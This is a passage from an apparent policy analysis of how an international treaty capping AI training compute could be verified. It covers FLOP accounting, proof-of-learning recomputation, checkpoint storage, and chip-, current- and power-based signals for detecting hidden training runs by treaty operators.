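Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often for a particular task. Suppose the original training takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuning takes another 2 × 10^25. Each is below the threshold if counted as a separate run, but together they exceed it. The agreement could require any run that starts from a checkpoint to count the compute already used to produce that checkpoint. But then a small company that spent a few hours adapting a large open model might exceed the threshold. The separate 10^23 limit in the MIRI draft avoids this problem for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, because only the new training counts towards it.

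The computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a program scores them, and the computers adjust the weights to favour the successful ones. Generating rollouts is inference, since the weights stay fixed during this step, and it can take most of the arithmetic. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates ten rollouts and trains on one of them, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%.

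A rule that ignored rollouts would therefore count less than a quarter of the work in this case. It would also let the operator claim that the 60,000 "customer" accelerators were only answering questions, because producing rollouts looks much the same. Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but does not mention rollouts, so two governments using it could still disagree about whether rollouts count.

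Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, raises a similar question. A model with one trillion weights uses about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to write ten trillion tokens, a fifth of the threshold. Excluding this would let the operator keep a large part of the compute for a capable model out of the total, though one could argue for excluding it because the operator may use the same text to train several models or buy it from another company. A reasonable compromise might be to count synthetic data that the operator generates for its own training, since the verifier can check it against the site's records, and to require the operator to disclose anything it buys.

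A run can also use several sites at once. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. At the example's speeds, two such groups would pass 10^26 FLOP in about ten months, although neither would alone. MIRI points out that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread their training over small ones. The agreement should therefore define a run by the weights it produces, wherever the accelerators are.

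Number format also matters, because many accelerators work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues count the higher of the actual operations and their 16-bit equivalent, so an operator cannot lower its total by switching to shorter numbers.

### Choosing the signals

Once the claims are clear, the drafters can ask which signals would test them. Baker and colleagues assessed verification methods on effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, cost and speed of setup, and much the same criteria apply to individual signals.

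A good signal gives different readings for compliant and non-compliant work. The site's total electricity bill is a poor signal because training and inference can both keep the accelerators busy. False alarms matter as much as missed violations, especially if violations are rare. Suppose a violation occurs in one month out of 50 and a signal detects 90% of violations. If the signal also raises an alarm in 10% of the months without a violation, only about 16% of its alarms are genuine. Reducing that false alarm rate to 1% raises the genuine share to about 65%.

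The verifier must also consider who produces the signal and who could alter it. An operator can write anything in its own log of customer requests, but a sealed meter that both sides have examined is harder to falsify. A chip manufacturer's records fall in between. Baker and colleagues note that a manufacturer could collude with the operator, particularly if both are in the same country.

Even an independent signal may be easy to evade, because the operator will have read the list of signals and can arrange its work so that the readings look right. For example, it might do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern of power use, which would free some accelerators for a hidden run. Baker and colleagues think researchers should test whether this is feasible before anyone relies on such patterns.

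Some signals also compromise secrecy more than others, since a training log reveals far more than an hourly power total. Some are more expensive too. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre's electricity use, but precise readings for each accelerator may require engineers to redesign the servers and fit a small device to every chip. Some signals would need accelerators with new security features. Replacing all 100,000 accelerators would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, the H100 price that Baker and colleagues use. A signal that works with the existing equipment may therefore be preferable even if it is less precise.

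### Why the signals should fail differently

No signal is likely to do well on every criterion, so the list needs several signals for each important claim. Two signals that each miss 20% of violations will both miss the same violation only 4% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if anything that defeats one also defeats the other.

Two meters on the same power cable are an example of the second case, because both miss a hidden generator. Combining one meter with the manufacturer's delivery records would be better, because a generator that powers 8,000 extra accelerators does not hide their purchase.

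The 4% figure is a best case, since a determined operator will try to defeat both signals. Asking whether a single trick would work against both is probably more useful than multiplying the probabilities. Adding signals also adds false alarms. If either of two signals can start an inquiry, and each raises a false alarm in 1% of months, an honest operator faces an inquiry in up to 2% of months.

### Sites that nobody declared

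Every reading from the example site would be the same whether or not a secret second site existed. Evidence about other sites therefore has to come from elsewhere, mainly records of where chips went and observation of possible sites.

Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips because secret data centres are hard to find and can be used together, while the supply chain for chips is narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. If the manufacturer's records show that it delivered 112,000 accelerators to the operator and inspectors find 100,000, the missing 12,000 are more than enough for a hidden run.

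The MIRI draft shows what an inventory might require. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities and to register the chips by type, quantity, location and, where available, serial number. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction, so that an operator couldn't hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

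Inventories are much less reliable for chips that manufacturers have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but the paper estimates that something like a million would remain unaccounted for. If those chips are comparable to the ones in the example, less than 1% of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

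Outside observation can narrow the gap. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building, so analysts can often identify it in satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. One classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. Intelligence agencies may do better than this single open study, but it did not test deliberate concealment, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out.

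A year-long run at the example threshold needs about 7,900 accelerators, slightly fewer than satellites can reliably detect. An operator could make detection even harder by splitting the accelerators between several buildings.

Only some outside observation requires the other country's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods partly on this basis. Satellite images need little or no access, so the verifier can collect them whatever the agreement contains. Electricity companies' records and low-level flights over suspected sites generally need the suspected country's permission, so the parties should include them in the agreement if they want to use them.

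## Records supplied by the operator and how they are checked

Satellite images and delivery records can show where accelerators are, but only the operator has a full record of what they compute. To test the claims about run size and run identity, the verifier needs the operator's records and a way to check them without relying on the operator's honesty.

### What the operator has to record

For the declared run at the example site, the useful records are:

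- the training code and its settings, such as how much data each step uses and how large the adjustments are
- the training data in the exact order of use, or a commitment to it
- checkpoints at fixed intervals, including the running averages that the training program uses to calculate its next adjustment
- job logs, which show when each job started, failed, restarted and ended
- chip assignments, which show which accelerators worked on which job, and when

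Someone else can use the code, data and checkpoints to repeat part of the run. The job logs and chip assignments connect the run to the hardware, so the verifier can subtract the run's chip-hours from the site's total.

A small omission can make these records useless. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-weight language model so that outsiders can repeat any step. Their program skipped five steps whenever the adjustments to the weights became unusually large, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. Anyone who repeated the run without that rule would get different weights from the first skip onwards. Engineering problems also forced them to restart from a saved checkpoint several times, so the computers did some steps twice. A job log has to show these repeats because they use chip-hours without advancing the model.

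### Shavit's scheme, step by step

An operator could write all these records without training anything, so something has to tie them to the accelerators. The snapshots and transcripts in Shavit's 2023 design are meant to do this. The full procedure is:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in his example, the firmware on each chip (its built-in software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a fragment of the weights. The timing has to be random because the operator could otherwise load false weights just before a snapshot.
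2. The firmware computes a fingerprint of the fragment. It stores the fingerprint in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The operator keeps the fragment itself.
3. The operator keeps the transcript (the settings, data and checkpoints) and gives the verifier fingerprints of it.
4. The verifier chooses chips at random and inspects them. Inspectors check the serial number, read the stored fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
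5. For each fingerprint, the operator must produce a transcript that accounts for the fragment. The two sides then repeat parts of the training, on computers they both trust, to test the transcript.
6. If the transcript passes, the verifier can use it to check the rule, for example by adding up the run's FLOP.

The scheme depends on how unlikely any particular fragment is. Each fragment contains millions or billions of numbers, so an operator would probably find it very hard to invent a different training history that ends in exactly those numbers. Shavit considers this plausible but does not prove it.

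Shavit calculates that a verifier would need only about 60 chip inspections a year at a site with 100,000 chips to have a 90% chance of catching a run that breaks a threshold of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. For a threshold of 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP, it would need about 3,000. These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold contains no evidence of a violation. To catch smaller violations, the verifier can do the calculation with half the threshold.

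Snapshots could also help verify that the 60,000 accelerators that are said to serve customers are really doing so. Inference leaves the weights fixed, so every snapshot from those chips should match a fragment of a declared model.

The scheme needs firmware that can find the weights in a chip's memory, which is difficult because different training programs put them in different places. The chips may also be doing unrelated work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit says there is no straightforward way to tell this apart from training. If the accelerators at the example site cannot take snapshots, the verifier can still test whether a transcript is consistent, but it needs other evidence that the run happened on those accelerators, possibly fingerprints of the site's network traffic.

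### Repeating part of the run

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the run itself, so the verifier repeats a sample. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version of this method, in which the trainer combines the fingerprints of the checkpoints and data into a single fingerprint. A verifier can then repeat any stretch of training and confirm that it belongs to the committed run.

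*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia and colleagues, gives the procedure that Shavit adapts. The verifier repeats the training between two recorded checkpoints and accepts the result if it comes close enough to the second one:

```
distance(recorded checkpoint, recomputed checkpoint) < tolerance
```

The distance combines the differences between all corresponding weights into one number. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a pass means the next checkpoint is plausible, not that the recorded computation produced it exactly.

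Jia and colleagues wanted to settle who owns a model. A thief who has only the final weights would struggle to invent the checkpoints that led to them. The operator in the example is a harder opponent because it has the real training history and can alter it. It might also be willing to spend more computation on a forgery than the original run used.

*Proof-of-Learning* has the verifier check the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, so a forger who knows this can try to keep the false changes small. Later researchers constructed false records that pass the test and take less computation to produce than honest training. If the verifier selects changes at random, a forger can no longer avoid the check by keeping false changes small, but Baker and colleagues still list code and data designed to fool partial recomputation as an open problem.

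Proof-of-training-data, from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, focuses on which data produced a model. According to Donaghy and colleagues, both it and proof-of-learning give only probabilistic assurance and could miss a backdoor that someone planted with a few data points. This limitation matters a lot for a rule about what a model may learn, but much less for the example rule, because a few extra data points add almost nothing to a run's total FLOP.

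### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − p. The chance that k random checks all land on genuine records is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false record is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the example of 3,200 checks when 0.1% of the records are false:

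```
1 − 0.999^3200  ≈  1 − 0.04  =  0.96
```

The verifier finds a false record with about 96% probability, whether the site has a million records or a billion.

An operator that wants to hide a large run needs many more false records than that. Suppose it reports segments of the declared run that its accelerators never computed, and uses the time for a hidden run. To free 10^26 FLOP from a declared run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it has to fake a third of the segments. Eight random checks then have a 96% chance of catching it. With the buffer that Baker and colleagues suggest, the verifier looks for half as much hidden work, so a sixth of the segments would be false and the verifier would need 18 checks for the same chance of catching it.

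The formula holds only under three conditions:

- The operator must not be able to predict the choice. If the verifier reveals its selections during the run and stops after an agreed number, the operator can safely fake everything that follows.
- The records must be complete. A run that the operator never entered in its records has no chance of selection. The segments also have to join up, so that each one starts from the weights with which the previous one ended. Otherwise, the operator could supply genuine segments from a different run.
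- Each check must be decisive. If a check recognises only half of the false records it examines, the 3,200 checks find one with about 80% probability instead of 96%.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on small neural networks. In the test, a forger trained for only part of the run and submitted copies of its last real checkpoint for the rest. The verifier repeated ten random segments of 50 steps each.

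| Share of the run that was faked | Forgeries that should pass, at most | Forgeries that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49%, depending on the type of network |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The worst result was for image classifiers with 10% of the run faked, where 22 of 45 forgeries passed. In 21 of those, the ten checks missed the faked part by chance. In the other, the verifier selected a partly faked segment, but the forger had really computed its first 35 steps, and the remaining error was within the tolerance.

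Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect the forgeries from training statistics alone. The forger had copied these statistics from genuine training, and no detector did much better than chance. A verifier should therefore not accept a training log just because its curves look normal.

The largest network in the experiment had only about 500,000 weights, and a model with one trillion weights is two million times larger. The forger also made no attempt to design records that would survive recomputation. The ten sampled checks would have caught a single altered segment only 1.5–12% of the time.

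### Why honest recomputation can give different numbers

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504:

```
(65504 − 65504) + 1  =  0 + 1           =  1
65504 + (−65504 + 1) =  65504 − 65504   =  0
```

In the second line, −65,503 does not exist in the 16-bit format, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

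An accelerator adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different accelerator models combine them in different orders. Badash and colleagues ran the same short multiplication on two Nvidia GPUs and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Even the same machine can give different results on different days. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, this typically happens in training when several parts of a chip add to the same total and the order depends on which part finishes first.

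Each step of training starts from the results of the previous one, so small differences can grow. The verifier has to tolerate some error, but a larger tolerance also makes forgery easier. Nguyen and colleagues measured the error as a share of the distance that the weights moved during a segment, and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest tests. For the image classifiers, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a recorded checkpoint can be off by up to 84% of the distance the weights moved and still pass.

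### Reducing the tolerance

Much of the work since 2025 tries to make the numbers match exactly, so that no tolerance is needed. This is easiest if the verifier uses the same equipment as the operator. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference, explains that a verifier can require identical results if the model, software and type of chip are the same and the software adds numbers in a fixed order. If any of these differs, the verifier probably needs a statistical test.

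Estimates of the cost vary widely:

- *DeepSeek-V4* describes software for training and inference that gives identical results "with minimal performance overhead". This is the developer's own assessment, but it suggests that a large developer can find exact repeatability worthwhile for its own purposes, such as debugging.
- *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a cost of about 20% of the speed of matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI computing, for inference software with a fixed order.
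- *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version of such inference software reduced output by about 61.5%, and that later engineering cut the loss to about 34%. The same engineers extended the method to reinforcement learning.

Requiring exact agreement between different types of chip slows training much more. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote software that gives the same result on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors, but training with it was about five times slower than with standard software. At the example site, a 217-day run would then take almost three years, which operators are unlikely to accept. By comparison, a 20% loss of speed would add about 54 days.

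Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia GPUs round and add numbers, and wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This does not slow the operator down, and the verifier only needs to know which type of GPU did the work. But the program does not reproduce the rest of a training step, and an ordinary processor would be far too slow to repeat long stretches of a large run. The program may be more useful for settling a dispute about one calculation. An earlier method, from 2024, rounds away the differences between chips, but the operator has to store many rounding decisions.

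For the example site, the best option is probably a smaller verification cluster with the same type of accelerator and the same software. The site's 40,000 accelerators combine their results with one another, so the smaller cluster has to add those results in the same order, as well as keep a fixed order within each chip. Donaghy and colleagues do this by working through each accelerator's share in turn and adding the shares in the original sequence. They used 48 accelerators, so nobody yet knows how well the method works with 40,000.

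### How much storage the checkpoints need

In the *OPEN-1B* run, each weight took two bytes, and each of its two running averages took four. At ten bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a model with one trillion weights is about 10 terabytes. Some training programs also keep a more precise copy of the weights, which would bring the total to about 14 terabytes.

The total depends on how often the operator saves a checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints need more storage, but they make each segment shorter and therefore quicker to repeat. The table assumes a declared run of 217 days and a verification cluster of 1,000 accelerators working at the same utilisation as the operator's.

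| Interval | Checkpoints | Storage | Time to repeat one segment | Time to repeat 18 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5,208 | 52 petabytes | 40 hours | 30 days |
| 6 hours | 868 | 8.7 petabytes | 10 days | 180 days |
| 1 day | 217 | 2.2 petabytes | 40 days | 2 years |

Daily checkpoints are too far apart for a cluster of this size. Hourly checkpoints are workable, but they take up 52 petabytes for one run, which is a lot to store.

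Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage needed by checking in batches. The trainer commits to a batch of checkpoints, the verifier selects segments from it at random, and the trainer deletes the rest. In their tests, this took 5 to 17 times less storage. With hourly checkpoints and weekly batches, the example site would hold about 1.7 petabytes at a time, plus the selected segments. The verifier should select something from every week, so that the operator never knows that the checks are over. Deleted checkpoints cannot be recovered, so if an employee reports six months later that something was wrong in a particular week, the verifier can examine only the segments it selected.

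Exact repeatability would save both storage and computation. Donaghy and colleagues recorded a fingerprint of the model after every step but saved a full checkpoint only every 100 steps. An operator that did the same could recreate the weights at any step the verifier chose by training forward from the nearest earlier checkpoint on its own 40,000 accelerators. The verifier would compare the recreated weights with the recorded fingerprint and then repeat just one step. This only works if the numbers match exactly, since any rounding difference would change the fingerprint. Computing the fingerprints took about 6 seconds per step in the *OPEN-1B* run, where most steps lasted around 28 seconds. The developers expect to remove nearly all of that delay by computing them on the accelerators.

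### What the parties must settle before the run

The list has to fix the checkpoint interval, which the parties should choose together with the size of the verification cluster.

The list also has to include random seeds, the short numbers from which a program generates all its random choices. Training normally starts from random weights. Shavit would require the operator to generate these weights from a declared seed with a known method, so that the verifier can confirm that the run did not start from weights that had already been trained. Without this rule, the operator could split a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP into four runs of 7.5 × 10^25, each starting where the previous one ended, and describe them as four unrelated runs below the threshold.

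Shavit also suggests that the operator commit to the settings and the order of the data before training starts. The operator cannot yet know what weights the run will produce or when the chips will take snapshots, so it cannot design a false history to match them. This does not work for reinforcement learning, because the rollouts are generated during training. The operator could instead commit to each batch of rollouts before training on it, which would at least prevent it from rewriting them later.

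Software versions matter because an update can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the results. The operator will need to fix faults during the 217 days, so allowing updates would be more realistic than freezing all software, provided the operator records the exact version and saves a checkpoint at each change.

The parties should set the tolerance by repeating permitted work on both sides' equipment before the agreement takes effect. If they wait until a check has failed, the operator will argue for a tolerance loose enough for its records to pass, and the verifier will argue for a stricter one. The parties could require identical results wherever the hardware and software match, and allow a measured tolerance elsewhere.

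Finally, the list must specify a retention time. The verifier can't repeat a computation from a fingerprint alone, so the operator must keep the underlying data for as long as the verifier may ask for it. This period extends past the end of the run, because the verifier at the example site needs about a month to repeat 18 hourly segments, and longer if a result is disputed.

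## Signals the verifier can measure for itself

Recomputation can show that a recorded piece of training is genuine, but it cannot find work the operator never recorded. To test the claim that 60,000 of the site's accelerators only answered customers' questions, the verifier needs measurements of what the hardware was doing. The table lists the main candidate measurements, ordered from inside the chip outwards.

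| Signal | What it measures | Who controls the instrument | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | Power, temperature, memory use and similar readings | The operator, unless the chip protects the readings | Whether a chip is probably training |
| Timing and memory probes | How quickly a chip solves a test problem | The verifier sets the problem and times the answer, but the operator's chip does the work | Whether the chip has spare capacity |
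| Supply current | Rapid changes in the current feeding one accelerator | The verifier | Whether the chip is training, or doing anything it has not declared |
| Facility power | The electricity use of a hall or site | The verifier | Whether many chips are training in step, and roughly how much computation is possible |
| Bandwidth between groups of chips | How much data passes from one group to another | The verifier, if it installs or seals the links | Whether the groups are working on one large run |

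Training leaves physical traces. It takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and the chips also have to update the weights. In a large run, thousands of accelerators stop computing at about the same moment to exchange results, and their power use drops.

### Counters inside the chip

Nvidia's GPUs measure their own activity, and software can read the results without slowing the work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. None contains any of the model's weights or data.

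The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre model. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, and they had disguised 421 of those as other work. The rest were inference or ordinary computing, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier of 400 decision trees, which vote on each 30-second stretch, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It misclassified about 3% of non-training stretches as training, so a large site would need a stricter rule for raising an alarm.

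The classifier relied heavily on how the readings changed over time. A simpler test, based on how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory, could misclassify other jobs as training. This ratio is usually high in training, but 101 of the 286 non-training jobs that Rahman and Tajdari ran on an H100 also fell within the training range.

The researchers then played both attacker and verifier for five rounds, inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. Without retraining, the classifier missed some disguises completely. After training on examples of a disguise, it detected every run that used it. In the most informative test, the classifier had been trained on other disguises but not the one it faced. It detected 95% of training on average when the attacker did not know how it worked, and 43% in the worst case when the attacker did. It therefore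 seems sensible for a required-signals list to name the counters but leave out the classifier, which the verifier can keep private and update.

Rahman and Tajdari did better with several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over up to eight of them, probably because the chips have to communicate. This is encouraging for larger runs, but no experiment used more than one machine. The disguises also used standard AI software, whereas a government might write its own low-level code.

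In a test on a desktop computer, an ordinary plug-in power meter detected activity that the GPU's counters missed. Everything apart from the GPU used 68–80 watts during normal AI and scientific work, but some disguises kept the computer's main processor so busy that this rose to 180–230 watts.

### Why the counters need authentication

All of these results assume that the readings are genuine, but the operator's software reads the accelerator's counters and passes the values on. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator could invent the readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while a hidden job runs. A better classifier would not help, because the readings it received would look normal.

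Rahman and Tajdari say a trustworthy system needs three protections:

- **A protected path from the counter.** The monitoring program has to get its readings from a part of the chip that the operator's software cannot alter.
- **Signed readings.** The chip signs each batch with a secret key built into the hardware, and includes a fresh random number from the verifier. Without that number, the operator could send last week's readings again, and their signature would still be valid.
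- **Checked monitoring software.** The machine confirms at start-up that it is running the agreed program. Otherwise, the operator could substitute one that labels everything as inference.

According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), even the H100 has no sealed log, and anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Nvidia's "confidential computing" mode isolates work on the chip from the rest of the machine, but the company says the mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a state operator could well attempt.

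Authentication matters less when the suspect only rents the hardware, because the cloud company can read the counters on its own machines and a customer normally cannot change them. A national regulator that trusts the cloud company could therefore use counters now. At the example site, however, the suspect owns the machines, so a list that includes counters should either require the three protections as well or classify the readings as records supplied by the operator.

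### Timing and memory probes

Monfared and colleagues looked for a signal that would work even if the verifier trusted neither the accelerator nor its host computer. The verifier sends the accelerator a problem, checks the answer and measures how long it took, because an accelerator secretly doing other work should take longer.

The researchers designed four kinds of problem, including a search that thousands of parallel threads can share, a chain of calculations that the chip has to do in order, and large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as AI models.

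The remaining problem tests the chip's memory:

1. The verifier fills part of the accelerator's memory with random data, which the operator cannot compress.
2. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a fresh random number.
3. The accelerator has to combine this number with values scattered throughout the data and return a fingerprint of the result.
4. The verifier checks the fingerprint and the time.

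If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a hidden job, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. The extra delay is roughly the amount of data divided by the speed of that connection. An H100 can read 50 gigabytes from its own memory in about 0.015 seconds, but takes about 0.8 seconds to fetch the same amount over a 64-gigabyte-per-second connection. The verifier could measure that difference even over a network.

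In one experiment, a T4, a small Nvidia GPU, was given search problems while it was also running a language model. A model using 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the answers somewhat, and one using 9 gigabytes slowed them more. This shows that the probe responds to other work, but both models were doing inference, and the verifier cannot tell from a slow answer whether the competing job is training.

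Probes are therefore poorly suited to the 60,000 accelerators that serve customers, because the operator has declared them busy. They are better suited to accelerators that the operator says are switched on but idle. The verifier could fill most of the idle accelerators' memory with random data, leaving too little room for a large model.

The operator might also pass the problems to another chip. Monfared and colleagues use small differences in rounding to recognise the type of GPU that answered, but they cannot tell two GPUs of the same type apart, so an operator could use undeclared GPUs of the right type to answer in place of the declared ones. The researchers call their measurements heuristic indicators and do not claim that they prove anything about an operator determined to cheat.

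### The current feeding one accelerator

A sensor outside the chip avoids the problem of forged counters. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that detects the magnetic field of a changing current, around the cables supplying one Nvidia H200. The verifier would own the coil and the recorder, and the operator could not access the readings before the verifier received them.

The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, taking ten million measurements per second. The recordings covered 17 language models, each with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models absent from its training data.

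Training was recognisable mainly by the weight update, when the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory and so briefly uses less power. The useful part of the signal changes fewer than 20,000 times a second, and keeping only one measurement in 256 barely reduced accuracy, so a cheaper recorder would probably be enough.

The researchers made another 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, which slowed the training by between 28% and 69%. In each trial, the classifier had learned from three of the disguises and had to recognise the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but only between 48% and 88% for the other, depending on the model. Detection rose to at least 98% when the researchers added a second test for the brief fall in power during an update. They had designed this test with the difficult disguise in mind, so the higher figure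 does not show how well it would work against a new one.

Current probes are a demanding requirement. Inspectors would need access to every server and one probe for each of the 60,000 accelerators. At 200,000 measurements a second and two bytes per measurement, the probes would produce about two petabytes a day. They would have to analyse the readings on the spot and keep only the results, or the verifier could move a smaller number of probes between randomly chosen accelerators.

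The coil also records only changes in current, so it cannot measure total energy use. It helps identify the kind of work, but the verifier needs something else to estimate the amount.

### Examples of forbidden work or recordings of permitted work

The classifiers described so far learned from examples of training. The verifier can instead record what permitted work looks like on the operator's machines and investigate anything that differs. This approach needs no examples of forbidden work. It also makes training harder to hide, because the hidden training has to resemble one particular declared job, whereas to evade a classifier it only has to avoid looking like training.

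Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the comparison with permitted work on one H200, recording 23.4 hours of current. The reference recordings covered three permitted activities: reading users' prompts, generating answers and idling. A program learned what these looked like in five-second windows and scored each later window by how unusual it was. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with separate recordings of permitted work.

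The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, whether or not he had disguised it, although it had learned from neither kind. In another test, it monitored a day of recordings in which short periods of training alternated with inference. It raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows were unusual. It found all 188 hidden episodes that the recordings contained in full, the shortest of which lasted five seconds. The median delay before an alarm was three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

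These results warrant some caution. Most of the 8.8 hours was idle time, and the accelerator served users for less than half an hour. The 188 episodes all used the same kind of disguise, and Kimpson tested other kinds only on recordings he had used to develop the method. The model had 168 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than the trillion-weight model in the example. Most importantly, nobody tested Kimpson's program against an opponent who adapted to it. Rahman and Tajdari got their worst result when the attacker knew how their classifier worked.

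A classifier trained on the same H200 also found all 188 episodes, so the experiment does not show that reference recordings detect more than a classifier does. Their advantage is that they don't depend on examples collected elsewhere. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers, one labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

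A classifier's alarm means that the work looks like training, whereas an alarm from Kimpson's program means only that the work was not on the agreed list. In his tests, a scientific calculation set the program off almost continuously. The program suits a rule that requires the operator to declare everything its accelerators do, but it would raise constant alarms at a cloud site where customers can run whatever they like.

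I would favour reference recordings for the 60,000 accelerators at the example site if the operator serves only a few models and can declare each of them.

The verifier has to supervise the reference recordings, because leaving out a permitted job or letting the operator mix in training would undermine the method. Baker and colleagues propose making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware, which prevents contamination but works only if that hardware behaves like the operator's. A classifier is more practical when the permitted work is too varied to record.

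### Power for a hall or a whole site

A meter on the main supply is much easier to install than thousands of probes, but the level of power use reveals little by itself. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that a steady load of 10 megawatts does not distinguish an AI site from other large electricity users. The rhythm of the load may be more informative, because the accelerators in a large run compute and communicate in step, typically about once a second.

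Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, worked out how a verifier could find this rhythm. A slow chip or an overloaded network link can change its speed, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Their method divides five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

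```
score = (strength of the oscillation, added over all frames
         − penalty × total change in frequency) ÷ number of frames
```

Training makes power use oscillate strongly at a frequency that drifts slowly, so it scores well. Power use during inference also fluctuates, but no single frequency stays strong for long, and a path that jumps between frequencies incurs a large penalty.

In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

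The study also shows that a list of required signals has to specify how a meter samples and averages power. The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Meters that filter out rapid changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second. When each reading was averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32%, because the high and low parts of the cycle largely cancelled out. An entry that required only "power readings" would allow the operator to supply hourly totals, which don't show the cycle at all.

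Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only an extreme disruption of the training schedule worked well, and its strongest form concealed training in 73% of the five-minute periods. But a large run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can combine evidence from many periods. After a day, the method detected 87% of these runs, with false alarms on about 0.1% of days without a training run.

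In a small experiment, the disruption also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93%. If that figure held for large models, a hidden run equivalent to 10^26 FLOP would need about 15,000 of the example site's accelerators for a year, up from 7,900. However, the experiment used a model with only 30 million weights, and the penalty could be quite different for one with a trillion.

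Nobody has tested the method on a real data centre. The simulated training follows published descriptions of power use, but the researchers had to build their own model of inference. They focused on sites where one run dominates, and tested no share below 20% of the load. A hidden run on 8,000 of the example site's accelerators would be well below that share, so it is unclear whether the method would find it.

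The declared run's 40,000 accelerators would produce their own strong rhythm in power draw, so the verifier would need separate meters for the halls that serve customers. The list should specify which circuits each meter covers.

Inference on a large batch of stored documents may produce a similar rhythm, and power controllers sometimes oscillate on their own. The operator could also hide a real rhythm with batteries that charge and discharge in time with it, and might install such batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid. A meter between the batteries and the accelerators would still detect the rhythm, which is another reason for the list to specify where each meter goes.

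### How much hidden computation a meter can rule out

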